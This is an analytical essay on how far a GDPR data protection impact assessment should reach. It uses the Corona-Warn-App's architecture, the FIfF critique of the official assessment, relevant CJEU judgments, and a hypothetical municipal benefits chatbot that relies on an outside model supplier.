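# How far an AI risk assessment should reach: the boundary problem in the Corona-Warn-App and in AI services built on outside suppliers

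## The parts of a contact-tracing system and of an AI service, and who runs them

A risk assessment of a digital service examines the parts inside the assessment boundary and takes the rest for granted. The boundary is fairly simple to draw when one organisation builds and runs everything, but few services now work that way. A public body may publish an app without owning the phone's operating system or the servers behind the app, although people's data pass through all of them. An organisation that offers an AI chatbot often rents the language model from an outside company and has no copy to inspect.

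The Corona-Warn-App, Germany's official contact-tracing app during the COVID-19 pandemic, is unusually well documented because its developers published its source code and server design. The Robert Koch-Institut, Germany's federal public-health agency, released the app on 16 June 2020, and users could warn one another through it until 30 April 2023. In that time, people downloaded it more than 48 million times and shared nine million positive test results, according to the German federal government's notice *Corona-Warn-App to go into hibernation mode*.

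### One infection, from daily key to warning

Suppose Anna and Ben, two strangers who both have the app, sit side by side on a train on Monday. Anna is infected but has no symptoms yet.

Once a day Anna's phone generates a random 16-byte number, the daily key. The phone does not broadcast this key. It computes a series of short-lived identifiers from it and sends those out over Bluetooth. The arithmetic is in Google's *Exposure Notification Cryptography Specification* (2020), which divides time into ten-minute intervals, 144 to a day. Leaving out some fixed padding, it comes to this:

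identifier = AES(HKDF(daily key), number of the current interval)

HKDF is a standard function for deriving one secret key from another, and AES is a standard cipher. Anyone who holds the daily key can recompute all of that day's identifiers, but without it, someone who picks up two identifiers cannot tell that they came from the same phone. The identifier changes about every 15 minutes, according to Google's *Exposure Notification Bluetooth Specification*, so that nobody with a Bluetooth receiver can follow Anna's phone around town.

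Ben's phone scans for identifiers from other phones in short bursts to save battery. The Corona-Warn-App project's architecture document assumes about four seconds of listening every three minutes, so some brief encounters go unrecorded. Along with each identifier, the phone stores the date, the length of the contact and the signal strength, and it keeps them for 14 days. The system does not collect location data. The scanning and storage happen inside the exposure-notification framework, which Apple and Google built for their mobile operating systems. The app itself cannot read the stored identifiers.

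On Thursday Anna takes a laboratory test. The test site gives her a QR code containing a unique number, and she scans it. The app scrambles the number with a one-way function (a hash) and registers it with a verification server, which returns a digital access token. The server issues only one token per code, so nobody who finds Anna's slip of paper later can use it to fetch her result. The laboratory sends the result, under the same scrambled number, to a test-result server, which Anna's phone checks regularly. The developers had rejected the more usual push notification because it would have travelled through Apple's or Google's messaging service, and even an empty message would have revealed that she had taken a test.

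The laboratory also reports a positive result to the local health office, with Anna's name, address and date of birth. German law required this before the app existed, and it happens whether or not she uses the app.

Anna's result is positive, and the app asks whether she wants to warn others. If she agrees, the app gets a one-time transaction number from the verification server and sends it to the upload server with her daily keys for up to the past 14 days. The upload server checks the transaction number and stores the keys. If Anna had lost her QR code, she could have called a hotline instead. According to the Robert Koch-Institut's *Datenschutzerklärung Corona-Warn-App*, the app's privacy notice, a hotline agent asks the caller some questions to check that the story is plausible, takes down a phone number, generates a code and calls back to read it out. The hotline deletes the phone number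 within an hour.

The upload server now bundles Anna's keys with those of everyone else who has reported a positive test. It shuffles them so that one person's keys do not sit next to each other, and signs the file. A content delivery network, a group of servers that delivers copies of the same file to large numbers of users, then distributes it. Every phone with the app downloads every key. The developers expected each phone to download about 1.5 megabytes a day if there were 2,000 new cases daily.

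Ben's app hands the downloaded keys to the exposure-notification framework. The framework recomputes the 144 possible identifiers for each key and compares them with those it has stored, allowing a difference of two hours either way. Anna's identifiers from Monday match. The framework then gives the app a description of the encounter, divided into windows of at most 30 minutes, without the identifier. The app weights the minutes by signal strength, multiplies them by an estimate of how infectious the other person was on that day, and adds up the results. If the total passes a threshold, the app warns Ben. The weights and thresholds come from the upload server, so the Robert Koch-Institut could change who received a warning without publishing a new version of the app. The institute could not find out whether Ben in particular had received one, because the calculation stays on his phone.

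### Who ran each part

The German software company SAP developed the Corona-Warn-App, and Deutsche Telekom ran the servers, as the project's page on its test-result server explains. Both companies worked for the Robert Koch-Institut. The system also had parts other than the app and the servers.

| Part | What it did | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|
| App | Calculated the risk; showed warnings and test results | Robert Koch-Institut as publisher; SAP as developer |
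| Exposure-notification framework | Created keys; sent, received, stored and matched identifiers | Apple on iPhones, Google on Android phones |
| App stores | Delivered the app and its updates | Apple and Google |
| Upload server | Accepted daily keys; supplied keys and settings for download | Deutsche Telekom, for the institute |
| Content delivery network | Sent the files to all phones | T-Systems, a Telekom subsidiary |
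| Verification server | Issued tokens and transaction numbers | Deutsche Telekom, for the institute |
| Verification portal | Let authorised staff generate codes for callers | Deutsche Telekom, for the institute |
| Test-result server | Held results until phones fetched them | Deutsche Telekom, for the institute |
| Hotline | Questioned callers and gave out codes | Contractors, for the institute |
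| Laboratories | Analysed samples and reported results | The laboratories themselves, 270 at the peak |
| Health offices | Contacted infected people; could also give out codes | Local health authorities |

The servers were in Germany. Telekom lists data centres in Magdeburg and Biere for T Cloud Public, the hosting service that the project used. The framework was part of the operating system on iPhones, while on Android phones it was part of Google Play Services, which Google updates separately. The Robert Koch-Institut told users in its privacy notice that the framework was not part of the app, was covered by Apple's and Google's privacy terms, and was outside the institute's influence. The institute also had no influence over deletion, because Apple and Google set the 14-day limit on stored contacts.

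An inventory made on the day of the app's release would have missed two later additions to the list. When rapid tests were introduced, about 20,000 test centres joined the laboratories, many with their own booking systems that fed results into the app. A European gateway also began to exchange daily keys between national servers, so that a German user's keys could reach phones in Italy.

### "Decentralised", and why an upload still carries an IP address

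Germany first planned a centralised system but switched to a decentralised one after digital-rights groups and researchers objected, according to the campaign organisation EFF. In a centralised design, an infected person's phone uploads its contacts, and a server works out whom to warn. The server's operator can then reconstruct who met whom. Troncoso, Payer and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing*, proposed the decentralised design that Apple and Google later built on. In this design, the phones store the contacts and do the matching. The server only passes on identifiers from people who have tested positive, so its operator has no contact data that it could be forced to hand over.

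So a decentralised system still has a centre, but the centre holds much less data. In April 2020, two months before the app came out, a group of German data-protection analysts compared three designs in *Data Protection Impact Assessment for the Corona App* (Bock, Kühne and colleagues, 2020). In the centralised one, operators and authorities could identify every user and every contact. In a fully decentralised one they could no longer do either, but in all three designs they could identify the people who had tested positive.

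The reason lies mainly in how the internet works, not in the app. A device that sends something to a server must include its IP address so that the server can reply. Only people with a positive test upload genuine daily keys, so whoever operates the upload server receives an IP address and learns that somebody using it has COVID-19. Rehak and Kühne, two of the same analysts, emphasise this point in a later paper, *The processing goes far beyond "the app"* (2022).

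The developers knew this and took precautions. Healthy users' phones sent dummy uploads at random times so that someone watching the network could not pick out the infected. Klingbeil, the app's solution architect, gave a public talk on this kind of plausible deniability. The dummies do not hide infected users from the operator, whose server has to tell real uploads from dummy ones to discard the dummies. A separate step addressed this by stripping the IP address and other connection details from each upload before storage. Google's specification also forbids the server to keep such details once it has added the keys to the day's list. Both measures work only as long as the people running the servers carry them out.

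Troncoso and colleagues call the identifiers on the server anonymous. The institute's official assessment was more cautious. Rehak, Kühne and Bock (2022), in *Analysis and constructive criticism of the official data protection impact assessment*, quote it as accepting that even anonymous data become personal data for the institute while it handles them in connection with an IP address. The cautious reading seems right about the moment of upload. Some hours later, the keys on their own in a shuffled file are much harder to trace to anyone.

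Network operators also hold records of the system's traffic. Reelfs, Hohlfeld and Poese (2020), in *Corona-Warn-App*, obtained samples of traffic data from routers at the data centre that hosted the system. From about 3.3 million connections over ten days in June 2020, they could map interest in the app across almost every German district without needing anything from the app or any phone. They worked with anonymised addresses and downloads, and could not have detected an infected person.

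### Controller, processor and impact assessment

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has names for these roles. It applies to processing, which covers practically anything someone does with personal data, from collecting to deleting it, by machine or by hand. The *controller* is whoever determines the purposes and means of the processing. The Robert Koch-Institut named itself as controller for the Corona-Warn-App. Rehak and Kühne agree that it is the controller and add that users cannot share the role, whether or not the system is decentralised, because they have no say in the purpose and can configure nothing in the app.

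A *processor* handles personal data on the controller's behalf, under a contract. Deutsche Telekom and SAP were processors for the institute. A processor may bring in sub-processors, companies that do part of its work and may have no contract with the controller. Organisations that together decide the purposes and means of processing are joint controllers under the law. Apple and Google do not fit neatly into any of these categories, because they ran an essential part of the system but took no instructions from the institute about it.

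Article 35 of the GDPR obliges the controller to carry out a data protection impact assessment, or DPIA, before it starts any processing that is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. A new technology that handles health data on a national scale clearly qualifies. Under paragraph 7 the assessment must contain at least:

- a systematic description of the planned processing operations and their purposes;
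- an assessment of whether those operations are necessary and proportionate to the purposes;
- an assessment of the risks to the rights and freedoms of the people concerned;
- the measures planned against those risks, including safeguards and ways of demonstrating compliance.

The institute published its assessment on 15 June 2020, the day before the release. All four requirements concern the processing and its consequences. The main dispute over the document became how far beyond the app the requirements oblige an assessor to look.

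### A housing-benefit chatbot

AI services divide up in a similar way. In an invented example, a town pays housing benefit to residents on low incomes, and its benefits office cannot keep up with phone calls, so the town puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about who can claim and how. The town is the *deployer*, the organisation that puts an AI service to use on people. The outside companies the chatbot depends on are its *suppliers*.

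A tenant opens the page on her phone. A script from an analytics supplier, which the town uses to count visitors, reports her visit, her IP address and the type of phone. She writes that she has been ill, that her employer has cut her hours, and that she can no longer cover the rent. She asks whether she can claim, and from when. The program behind the page receives her message on a server that the town rents from a cloud host. It first sends the text to another company's safety filter, which classifies messages as acceptable or not, based for instance on whether they contain threats or signs of an emergency.

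Next the program searches the retrieval index, a store of passages from the town's benefit rules and leaflets, for the few passages closest to her question. It combines these with her message and the town's standing instructions, and sends the text through the model API, the interface to a language model on the supplier's own machines. The model generates an answer, which the filter also checks before the page displays it. The program saves the exchange as a transcript. In the morning a caseworker reads the transcript and decides whether to open a claim, ask for payslips, or take no action.

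| Part | Who runs it | What reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Web page and the program behind it | The town's IT department | Everything the tenant types, and every answer |
| Retrieval index | The town; benefits staff choose the documents | The question, as a search query |
| Safety-filter service | A specialist company | The message and the answer |
| Model API | The model supplier | The message, the retrieved passages and the town's instructions |
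| Cloud host | A hosting company | Stored transcripts, the index and the server logs |
| Analytics supplier | An advertising or web-statistics company | IP address, device type, pages and times |
| The citizen's device | The tenant; the makers of its browser and operating system | Whatever she types and reads |
| Caseworker | An employee of the benefits office | The transcript |

The town is the controller, because it decided what the chatbot is for and which services to use. The cloud host, the filter company and the model supplier would normally be its processors. Any of them may have sub-processors. For example, the model supplier may rent its computers from a second cloud company that the town has never dealt with. If the analytics supplier also uses the visitor data to improve its own products, it is a controller for that use. None of the town's contracts covers the tenant's phone.

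As with the exposure-notification framework, the service cannot work without the model API, which an outside company runs largely on the terms it offers all its customers. However, Apple and Google's framework kept Ben's contacts on his phone, while the chatbot sends the tenant's account of her illness and rent to at least three companies before she sees any of the answer.

The caseworker is the only part of the chatbot that is not technology, much like the agent on the Corona-Warn-App's hotline. The tenant's money depends more directly on the caseworker than on anything else in the table. If the model gives the tenant the wrong starting date and the caseworker copies it into the claim, the tenant loses a month's rent, even though all the software ran without a fault.

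## The argument for assessing the processing and not the app

On 29 June 2020, two weeks after the Robert Koch-Institut published its impact assessment, six members of FIfF published a critique of it. FIfF is a German association of computer professionals concerned with the social effects of their field. *Analyse und konstruktive Kritik der offiziellen Datenschutzfolgenabschätzung der Corona-Warn-App* (Bock, Kühne and colleagues, 2020) called the app technically outstanding and credited the institute with recognising several real problems. Its main criticism was that the institute had looked at what the app did and neglected the rest of the processing.

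They did not number the steps of their reasoning, but it amounts to this:

1. The GDPR requires an assessment of processing, and an app is only a tool for some of the processing.
2. A purpose decides which operations belong together as one processing activity.
3. Whatever the purpose needs is part of that activity, whoever runs it.
4. Whoever chooses the means of processing has to answer for them, even if somebody else built them.
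5. If the controller cannot inspect a part, it must either record an *untreated risk*, one that no present measure reduces, or do without the part.

If all of this is right, the assessment should cover Apple and Google's framework as well as the servers and the hotline. The analysts also thought an assessor should look first at the controller.

### How much processing counts as one activity

The argument has a strong starting point in Article 35 of the GDPR, which requires an assessment of "processing operations" and mentions new technologies only as something that can make them riskier. Rehak and Kühne write that "the boundary of the app is not the boundary of the processing".

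The GDPR, though, defines processing so broadly that the term covers both a single upload and everything that happens between Anna's test and Ben's warning. The wording therefore does not settle how much processing one assessment has to cover, and the analysts need the purpose to determine which operations belong in the same assessment.

In their association's magazine, FIfF-Kommunikation (2020), Bock and colleagues limited that purpose to detecting and interrupting chains of infection, and they rejected extras such as an immunity pass or quarantine monitoring. Even this narrow purpose covers the data that stayed on the phone, which the institute, in its assessment, did not count as part of its own processing. Bock and colleagues replied that the app on the phone serves the purpose, and that the institute had commissioned its design and controlled its updates. They seem to be right, because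 the institute could have sent more or fewer people into quarantine by changing the risk threshold, even though every calculation took place on a phone.

One difficulty is that the controller defines the purpose of the processing. Anna's laboratory reports her result to the app's server for one purpose and to the health office for another. The analysts wanted the assessment to follow the data to the health offices and doctors, but the purpose of warning contacts does not obviously extend to them.

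The purpose is also a poor guide to whether an assessment should include parts that a service does not need. In the example of the town's housing-benefit chatbot, the analytics script contributes nothing to the tenant's answer, so an assessor who included only what the purpose needs would leave it out. Yet the script discloses to an outside company that somebody at the tenant's IP address was reading about housing benefit.

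### Wi-Fi, the framework and trust in the manufacturer

The sharpest disagreement was over the exposure-notification framework. The institute acknowledged that it could not examine the framework's inner workings and said it relied on the companies' descriptions. It argued that this was tolerable because people who use an Android phone or an iPhone have shown that they basically trust the manufacturer, or have at least come to terms with the privacy risks.

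This argument has some merit. The maker of a phone's operating system can in principle read anything on the phone, with or without a contact-tracing app. iPhone users therefore already trust Apple with their messages and photographs, even if they would not trust it with a list of Bluetooth identifiers.

Bock and colleagues nevertheless dismissed the argument as an evasion. They wrote that Wi-Fi, mobile reception, the camera and data storage are general functions of a phone that people use for many purposes. But the companies created the framework solely for official corona apps. It worked only with such apps, and the app could not run without it. Bock and colleagues therefore considered the framework one of the means by which the app achieved its purpose, not ordinary infrastructure.

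This answers the institute's point about trust fairly well. Before 2020, phones did not keep a fourteen-day record of whose phone had been nearby, so nobody who bought one then could have accepted the risks of such a record. The analysts claimed in FIfF-Kommunikation that Apple and Google were technically able to read the identifiers but had no authority to, though they did not say that either company did so. They also claimed that an assessor has to ask what protects users from that ability.

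The claim that the app could not run without the framework needs qualifying for Android. *Die Corona-Warn-App* (Kutschera, 2021), an interim review from the University of Würzburg, describes a variant that Android users could get from an alternative app store. It used components from the free-software project microG in place of Google's interface and was fully compatible with the official system. The purpose therefore required a framework on Android, but not necessarily Google's, and when an alternative exists, the controller can be asked to justify its choice. iPhones had no comparable alternative, because without Apple's interface the app would have had to stay open on the screen all the time.

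### What the distinction implies for a general-purpose model

The analysts contrast the framework with Wi-Fi on two grounds: the framework had only one use, and the app depended on it. Only the second is true of a language model. People use the same model to write software, translate letters and plan holidays, so it resembles Wi-Fi in its range of uses, but the town's chatbot cannot produce an answer without it.

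The app exposed people to a new record of their encounters and a new dependence on two companies to handle it properly. That is a better reason for including the framework in the assessment than the fact that it had only one use. The single use was good evidence of new exposure, but a component with a thousand uses can also create it. For example, the tenant's account of her illness reaches the model supplier only because the town decided to send it there. If having only one use were decisive, the town could treat the model as infrastructure and leave it out of the assessment, which would be strange because the model writes everything the tenant reads.

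The institute's point about trust is also weaker here than for phones. Anna at least chose her phone, whereas the tenant did not choose the model supplier and may never learn its name. Using the same company's chatbot at home for recipes would not mean she accepts its part in her benefit claim.

Wi-Fi also differs from the model in its effect on the answer. A router passes on encrypted data without reading it, and the tenant would get the same answer over mobile data. But the answer, including the date from which she can claim, might change if the town switched to another model.

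The model's general usefulness makes the town's work easier, because many other organisations depend on the same model and the town can use what they and the supplier have found out about it. The town still has to find out how the model handles local benefit rules, which nobody else is likely to test.

### Who answers for a part that somebody else built

The institute had a legal reason to separate itself from the framework. In a passage that Rehak and colleagues quote, it concluded that Apple and Google alone set the framework's terms and to that extent determined the purpose and essential means of its processing. Under the GDPR, that would make them controllers for that processing.

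Bock and colleagues thought the institute had stopped too early. The German health ministry had publicly opted for the companies' technology, and a controller does not have to decide every technical detail. The assessment should therefore have examined whether the German side and the companies were joint controllers, who must agree on how to divide their duties. They also doubted that the institute could simply name itself as controller, since the ministry had set the purpose and decided on an app.

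They are not entirely consistent about this. When Rehak and Kühne later denied that users shared the responsibility, they called the institute solely responsible, which is hard to reconcile with joint control by Apple and Google.

The most serious legal objection to the fourth step comes from *Fashion ID GmbH & Co. KG v Verbraucherzentrale NRW eV* (2019), a judgment of the EU's highest court, the CJEU. Fashion ID, an online clothes shop, had put Facebook's "Like" button on its website. As soon as a visitor opened the page, the button made their browser send personal data to Facebook, whether or not they clicked on it or had a Facebook account. The shop could not influence what Facebook did with the data.

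The CJEU held that the shop could still be a joint controller, but only for collecting the data and transmitting them to Facebook, not for what Facebook did with them afterwards. A party is a joint controller only for operations whose purposes and means it helps to determine, and not for earlier or later ones "in the overall chain of processing". Joint controllers need not bear equal responsibility. The case arose under the 1995 directive that preceded the GDPR, but the GDPR defines a controller in essentially the same way.

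The Fashion ID case gives both sides some support. Fashion ID became responsible by embedding a component it had not built, without needing access to the data. By the same reasoning, the institute may well have shared control over the recording of contacts, since it asked people to switch that function on. It would not have shared control over everything else Google's software did on the same phone. The fourth step is therefore too broad, because a controller that chooses a supplier is answerable for the choice and for the operations it sets in motion, but not for all the supplier's later conduct.

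### Liability and assessment can have different limits

The judgment establishes who is responsible for an operation. It does not cover impact assessments, which the old directive did not require. An assessor has to answer a different question: what she needs to know before the operation starts.

Fashion ID was jointly responsible for only one thing, sending visitors' data to Facebook. The risk of doing so depended almost entirely on what Facebook did next. If Facebook deleted the data within a second, the risk was small, and if it added them to a lasting profile of each visitor, the risk was much larger. An assessor who stopped at the moment of transmission could not judge that risk. Article 35 requires an assessment of the risks to people's rights and freedoms, and it does not limit these to risks that arise on the controller's own machines.

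So the assessment can reasonably cover more than the town is liable for. Describing how the model supplier stores messages does not make the town liable for that storage. This matters because an organisation that expected to become liable for every part it mentioned would have a good reason to mention as few as possible.

The controller may often be unable to know what happens later in the processing, but it can record that in an impact assessment. Whether it should then go ahead is a separate decision. A duty to inform visitors is harder to meet without that knowledge. The German court that referred the *Fashion ID* case to Luxembourg reasoned that a website operator does not know the extent or purpose of the other company's processing, so a duty to explain it would in practice amount to a ban on embedding outside content.

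### Whether the data are personal for every recipient

A supplier might argue that an assessment of personal-data processing can leave it out because it receives no personal data. The EU's highest court dealt with a version of this argument in *EDPS v SRB*, decided on 4 September 2025.

The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, asked the former shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular for comments. It sent some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte, with a random 33-character code in place of each name. The SRB kept the information linking codes to people, and Deloitte had no access to it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, found that the SRB should have told people that Deloitte would receive their comments.

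Like the FIfF analysts, the supervisor based its case partly on the purpose of the processing. In its oral pleading, the EDPS (2025) argued that the SRB and Deloitte were processing the data for the same purpose, and that separating their perspectives was "wholly artificial". The CJEU did separate them, holding that coded data are not personal data for everybody just because somebody has the key. The comments might not be personal data for Deloitte if it could not undo the coding or identify the people who wrote them in some other way, for instance by cross-checking with other information.

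The SRB still had a duty to inform people, whether or not the comments were personal data for Deloitte. That duty applies when the controller collects the data, and at that moment the comments were personal data for the SRB.

*Between Nuance and Caution* (Stalla-Bourdillon, 2025), a commentary on the judgment, warns against reading too much into it. A controller still needs to assess the risk that the recipient will identify people. The judges also left open whether a processor should count as a separate party for this purpose. The UK's data-protection regulator thinks it should not.

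Suppose the town removes the tenant's name before it sends her message to the model supplier. The message may still mention her employer, her illness and the month in which her hours were cut, which could be enough to identify her in a small place. The town could claim that the supplier receives no personal data only after examining what else the supplier holds and what it could do with it. The message remains personal data for the town itself, and the town must tell the tenant who receives it.

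### Parts that nobody outside can inspect

In the last and strictest step of the argument, Bock and colleagues wrote that the institute, which could not examine the framework, could not simply trust that it worked as described. The institute had to name the dependence on Apple and Google as a serious risk and admit that it had no proper remedy. They thought an assessor might even conclude that the app should not use the framework.

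The argument starts from a difference between data protection and IT security. A company may accept a risk to its own computers, but a controller that accepts a privacy risk does so on behalf of other people, who may not know about the risk.

Doing without the framework would also have done harm, because hardly anyone could have used the app on an iPhone and some people would have gone without a warning. Recording the risk is a much smaller burden, and it can have legal consequences. If a high risk remains after all the planned measures, Article 36 of the GDPR requires the controller to consult the supervisory authority before processing starts. The analysts point out in FIfF-Kommunikation that the authority may find that the processing cannot go ahead.

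The analysts considered access to the framework's source code the minimum that would come close to a safeguard. Access would have helped, but the findings of an inspection could soon have been out of date. In January 2021 the risk calculation stopped working on Android phones. Kutschera reports that Google fixed the fault within a day of its becoming known, by updating its interface on all the affected phones without any action by their owners. Google could have changed the framework just as quickly the day after an inspection. Reading the code is also only one way to learn about a closed component, and an outsider can observe what it sends and how it behaves.

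It therefore seems reasonable to require a record of the parts that cannot be checked. Requiring their removal is reasonable only if the unknown risk outweighs what people would lose without them.

### The controller as the first source of risk

IT security protects an organisation against attackers, whereas Rehak and Kühne argue that data protection has to start with the organisation that processes the data. Only then should it turn to platforms, service providers, users and outsiders. Writing in FIfF-Kommunikation, they call the operator the main attacker because it has the most power over the data and usually has an interest in collecting more or using what it has for other purposes. If it is careless, it also gives other people access to the data.

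Calling the controller an "attacker" is a working assumption, like an engineer's assumption that a part will fail, and not an accusation. It affects what counts as a safeguard. The institute argued that it would delete IP addresses at once, so the link between a person and an infection would last only for a "technical second". Bock and colleagues replied that a promise by the controller does not protect anyone from the controller. They proposed that one organisation should receive the uploads and remove the addresses, that a different one should store the keys, and that a law should make the separation binding.

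This is convincing as a test of safeguards but less useful for ranking risks, because a supplier may have more data than the controller, more skill in analysing them and fewer obligations to the people concerned. The benefits office could search old transcripts for signs of fraud, and the model supplier could keep the same messages for its own purposes. An assessor cannot know in advance which is worse, and should not rely on the word "main" to decide.

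This part of the critique had some effect. Rehak and colleagues reported in 2022 that the institute had since widened its assessment beyond the app and given more attention to the operator as a possible attacker. They thought it had still not dealt adequately with safeguards against Apple and Google.

### Why stop at the operating system?

If an assessment must cover everything the purpose requires, its boundary seems to have no natural end. The app needs the framework, which needs an operating system, which needs a chip, which needs electricity. The Advocate General in *Fashion ID*, who advises the judges, raised a similar problem with liability, asking who would then not be a joint controller. According to *CJEU Fashion ID Case*, a commentary by the law firm Bird & Bird, the judges answered only indirectly, by looking at who determined the purposes and means of each operation.

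An assessor who goes through the operations one by one also ends part of the regress. A power station performs no operation on personal data, so it is not part of the processing. The chip is harder to exclude, because it carries out every operation on the phone. General usefulness is a bad reason for leaving something out, as the language model example showed, so the chip can't be excluded just because it serves all the phone's functions equally.

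A better reason for leaving the chip outside the boundary is that nothing the institute could realistically have learned about it would have changed the institute's decisions. The institute could not choose people's phones for them. A flaw that exposed the contact records would probably have exposed passwords and messages too, and the manufacturer would have had to repair it whether or not the app existed. If someone had found a flaw that exposed contact records in particular, the chip would have belonged inside the boundary.

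This gives the assessor a *cut-off rule*, a stated criterion for leaving a component out. The regress objection is a good argument against promising to assess everything, but it does not favour stopping at the app, because that cut-off needs a reason just as much as stopping at the operating system does. Parts inside the boundary may need different amounts of attention, from a single sentence to months of testing.

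### Three rules for drawing the boundary

The dispute suggests three rules that an assessor could follow:

- The *purpose rule*: include what the purpose needs.
- The *control rule*: include what the assessor controls.
- The *harm rule*: include what could materially change the harm to people.

They give different results for four things outside the app.

| | Purpose rule | Control rule | Harm rule |
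|---|---|---|---|
| Wi-Fi | In, as one way to reach the servers | Out | In, but one question is enough |
| Exposure-notification framework | In | Out, except for the decision to use it | In |
| Telecom operator's IP records | Connection in, stored records out | Out | In |
| Employer who demands the app | Out | Out | In |

Whoever runs the Wi-Fi network in a café or an office can see that a phone is contacting the app's servers, which might give away a positive test. Healthy users' phones sent dummy uploads to prevent that, so the assessor only needs to record this safeguard.

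Under the control rule, the institute could leave out the framework, which recorded every encounter, because the institute had no influence over it. But that lack of influence is a reason to include the framework, since a component is harder to make safe when the institute cannot influence it.

An internet provider knows which customer had which IP address at a given time. The app needs the address during the connection but does not need the provider to keep a record of it afterwards. That record can be used to link an address in the institute's server log to a name. In its 2016 *Breyer* judgment, the EU's highest court held that IP addresses can be personal data for a website operator that has legal means to identify the visitor through the provider's information. Bock and colleagues argued that the institute had such means. If so, an assessor who ignored the provider's records would have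 underestimated the risk posed by the institute's own logs.

A warehouse might refuse entry to anyone who cannot show the app. The employer runs no part of the system, and its demand works against the system's purpose because, as Rehak and Kühne point out, people who fear disadvantages may leave their phones at home or switch between two devices. For a worker who could lose shifts over a warning, the employer may be the greatest danger, but only the harm rule includes the employer in the assessment.

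The law is less clear about this case than about the others. The analysts concede in FIfF-Kommunikation that Article 35 does not oblige a controller to examine the social setting of its processing. But the institute relied on users' consent, which is valid only if they give it freely, and pressure from an employer directly affects whether they do.

Under the control rule, the assessor can check what she includes, and the organisation can fix what she finds. The rule's great drawback is that the more an organisation outsources, the less it has to assess. A town that rented its model, filter and hosting from other companies would have to examine little more than a web page and a folder of leaflets.

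The harm rule gives the most sensible results in all four cases, but it is the hardest to apply. An assessor must know something about a component to tell whether it could change the harm, and two competent assessors may disagree about what "materially" means. An organisation in a hurry could use the word to exclude any component it did not want to assess. The purpose rule is easier to check, because an outsider can follow the data through each step and see whether a part is missing from the list.

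It therefore makes sense to start with the purpose, list everything it needs, and then use the harm rule to add outsiders such as the employer and to justify what to leave out. Control matters later, when the assessor decides who can act on each risk. The institute could not forbid employers from demanding the app, but it could have recommended a law against such demands, as the analysts wanted, and listed the risk as untreated until parliament passed one.

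## What published impact assessments included and left out

In April 2020, the FIfF analysts published a model impact assessment for Germany's future contact-tracing app, before they criticised anyone else's approach. Germany had not yet chosen a design or an operator for the app. The Robert Koch-Institut published the official assessment two months later. The two documents cover much the same system, so they show fairly well how an assessor's starting point affects what she includes.

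### The model assessment of April 2020

Bock and colleagues based their assessment on a single purpose, informing people at risk of infection. They divided the processing into three activities: recording contacts on the phone, authorising and uploading a positive result, and checking on every phone whether its owner had been exposed. Their chapter on threats covers operators, suppliers and authorities first, and hackers, trolls and stalkers last.

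This starting point led the analysts to ask what happens to people after a warning. Bluetooth signals pass through walls, so the app might record a long encounter between neighbours in separate flats, and one of them might have to quarantine for no reason. The analysts wanted ways to recall a mistaken report of illness, delete a wrongly recorded contact and contest any restrictions that followed. None of the designs then under discussion offered these. An assessor who looked only for software faults would probably have missed the problem, because the software would have been working as intended.

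The analysts later pointed out that they had needed only fourteen days. However, they were assessing a system that did not exist, so they could choose its features. If they did not know how a server would treat IP addresses, they could specify how it should. The institute's team had to describe real servers and a framework it could not inspect. The model assessment shows that an assessor can start from the purpose and reach a usable result, but it is weak evidence of how long it takes to assess a real system.

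### Server logs, phone data and servers in the official assessment

The official assessment had more than a hundred pages and five annexes. Its team took the analysts' model assessment into account as one of the external requirements, according to *Entwicklungsbegleitende, risikobasierte Datenschutzberatung* (Wagner and Harzendorf, 2023), a slide presentation about Deutsche Telekom's data-protection work on the app. The institute went further than the analysts on one point. It classed the list of uploaded keys as health data while the list was on the institute's servers, because each key belonged to an infected person.

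The promise to keep IP addresses for no longer than a "technical second" was only a plan for the log files of the upload server and the content delivery network. The institute did not explain which events the servers logged or who evaluated the logs. In an interview in FIfF-Kommunikation, Kirsten Bock said that the glossary and the main text also differed on how the servers handled data. This discrepancy mattered because the users' anonymity depended on that handling. Bock said that if connection data and content stayed together on the server, the whole discussion about pseudonyms was pointless.

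The institute did not count data on the phone as part of its own processing, which left gaps in what it told users. It told them that they could delete the app's record of encounters at any time, and that the keys in the operating system would stay in protected storage for two weeks. Rehak and colleagues asked whether a phone could still upload data that its owner had deleted. They also asked what protection the storage offered if users, the institute and the supervisory authorities had no control over it. An assessor who had treated the phone as part of the processing would have had to answer both questions.

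The servers appear in two of the assessment's diagrams, but the text describes their functions only roughly. The analysts found no explanation of how the risks differed from server to server. They differed considerably, since the test-result server also handled data about people who tested negative, whereas a genuine upload always revealed an infection. The team may well have known more than the report contains, because Wagner and Harzendorf list separate data-protection concepts for the test-result server, the verification server and the hotline.

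In its assessment, the institute also argued that nobody would feel forced to use the app because a significant part of the population had no suitable smartphone. To show that the app would be effective, however, it assumed that a large part of the population owned one and usually carried it. Rehak and colleagues wrote that the institute would have to give up one of these assumptions. Both could be true if, say, 75% of people had a suitable phone, but the first argument would then give little reassurance to those people, whom an employer could still pressure to use the app.

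The analysts also complained that the assessment had come out ten hours before the app, too late to influence the design or a public debate. Bock thought the team had written it after the fact. According to Wagner and Harzendorf, however, the first call took place on 4 May 2020, developers and data-protection advisers made decisions about the architecture together, and the team took the assessment to the federal data-protection commissioner on 9 and 12 June. Both accounts may be right, because the advisers could have influenced the design in May even if the team finished the written assessment last. But the public could not comment on the assessment before it was published.

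### What the institute repaired

In June 2020, Bock and colleagues listed four main deficits. Two years later, three of the six analysts reported what had become of those deficits.

| Deficit named in June 2020 | Status in 2022, according to Rehak and colleagues |
|---|---|
| The institute looked only at the app | Repaired |
| It did not treat the controller as a possible attacker | Repaired |
| It applied data-protection law too superficially | No longer on the list of main deficits, but several legal questions remained open |
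| It did not discuss effective safeguards against all risks | Not repaired, particularly for Apple and Google |

The institute's critics thought its assessment had improved "immensely", which counts in the institute's favour. Their verdict is hard to check, though, because the 2022 paper mostly repeats the criticism of the first version and covers the later changes in a few sentences, without comparing the old and new passages.

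Wagner and Harzendorf's presentation supports the first row of the table. By the end of the project, the team had rated the risks of six processing activities: tracing and warning, the hotline, the connections to laboratories, vaccination certificates, the European gateway and a voluntary data donation. Most of these go well beyond the app on the phone. The support for the second row is weaker. The team used more than ten attacker roles, each defined by know-how, motivation and resources. An operator could fill one of these roles, but operators are dangerous mainly because of their access, and they need little know-how to read their own logs.

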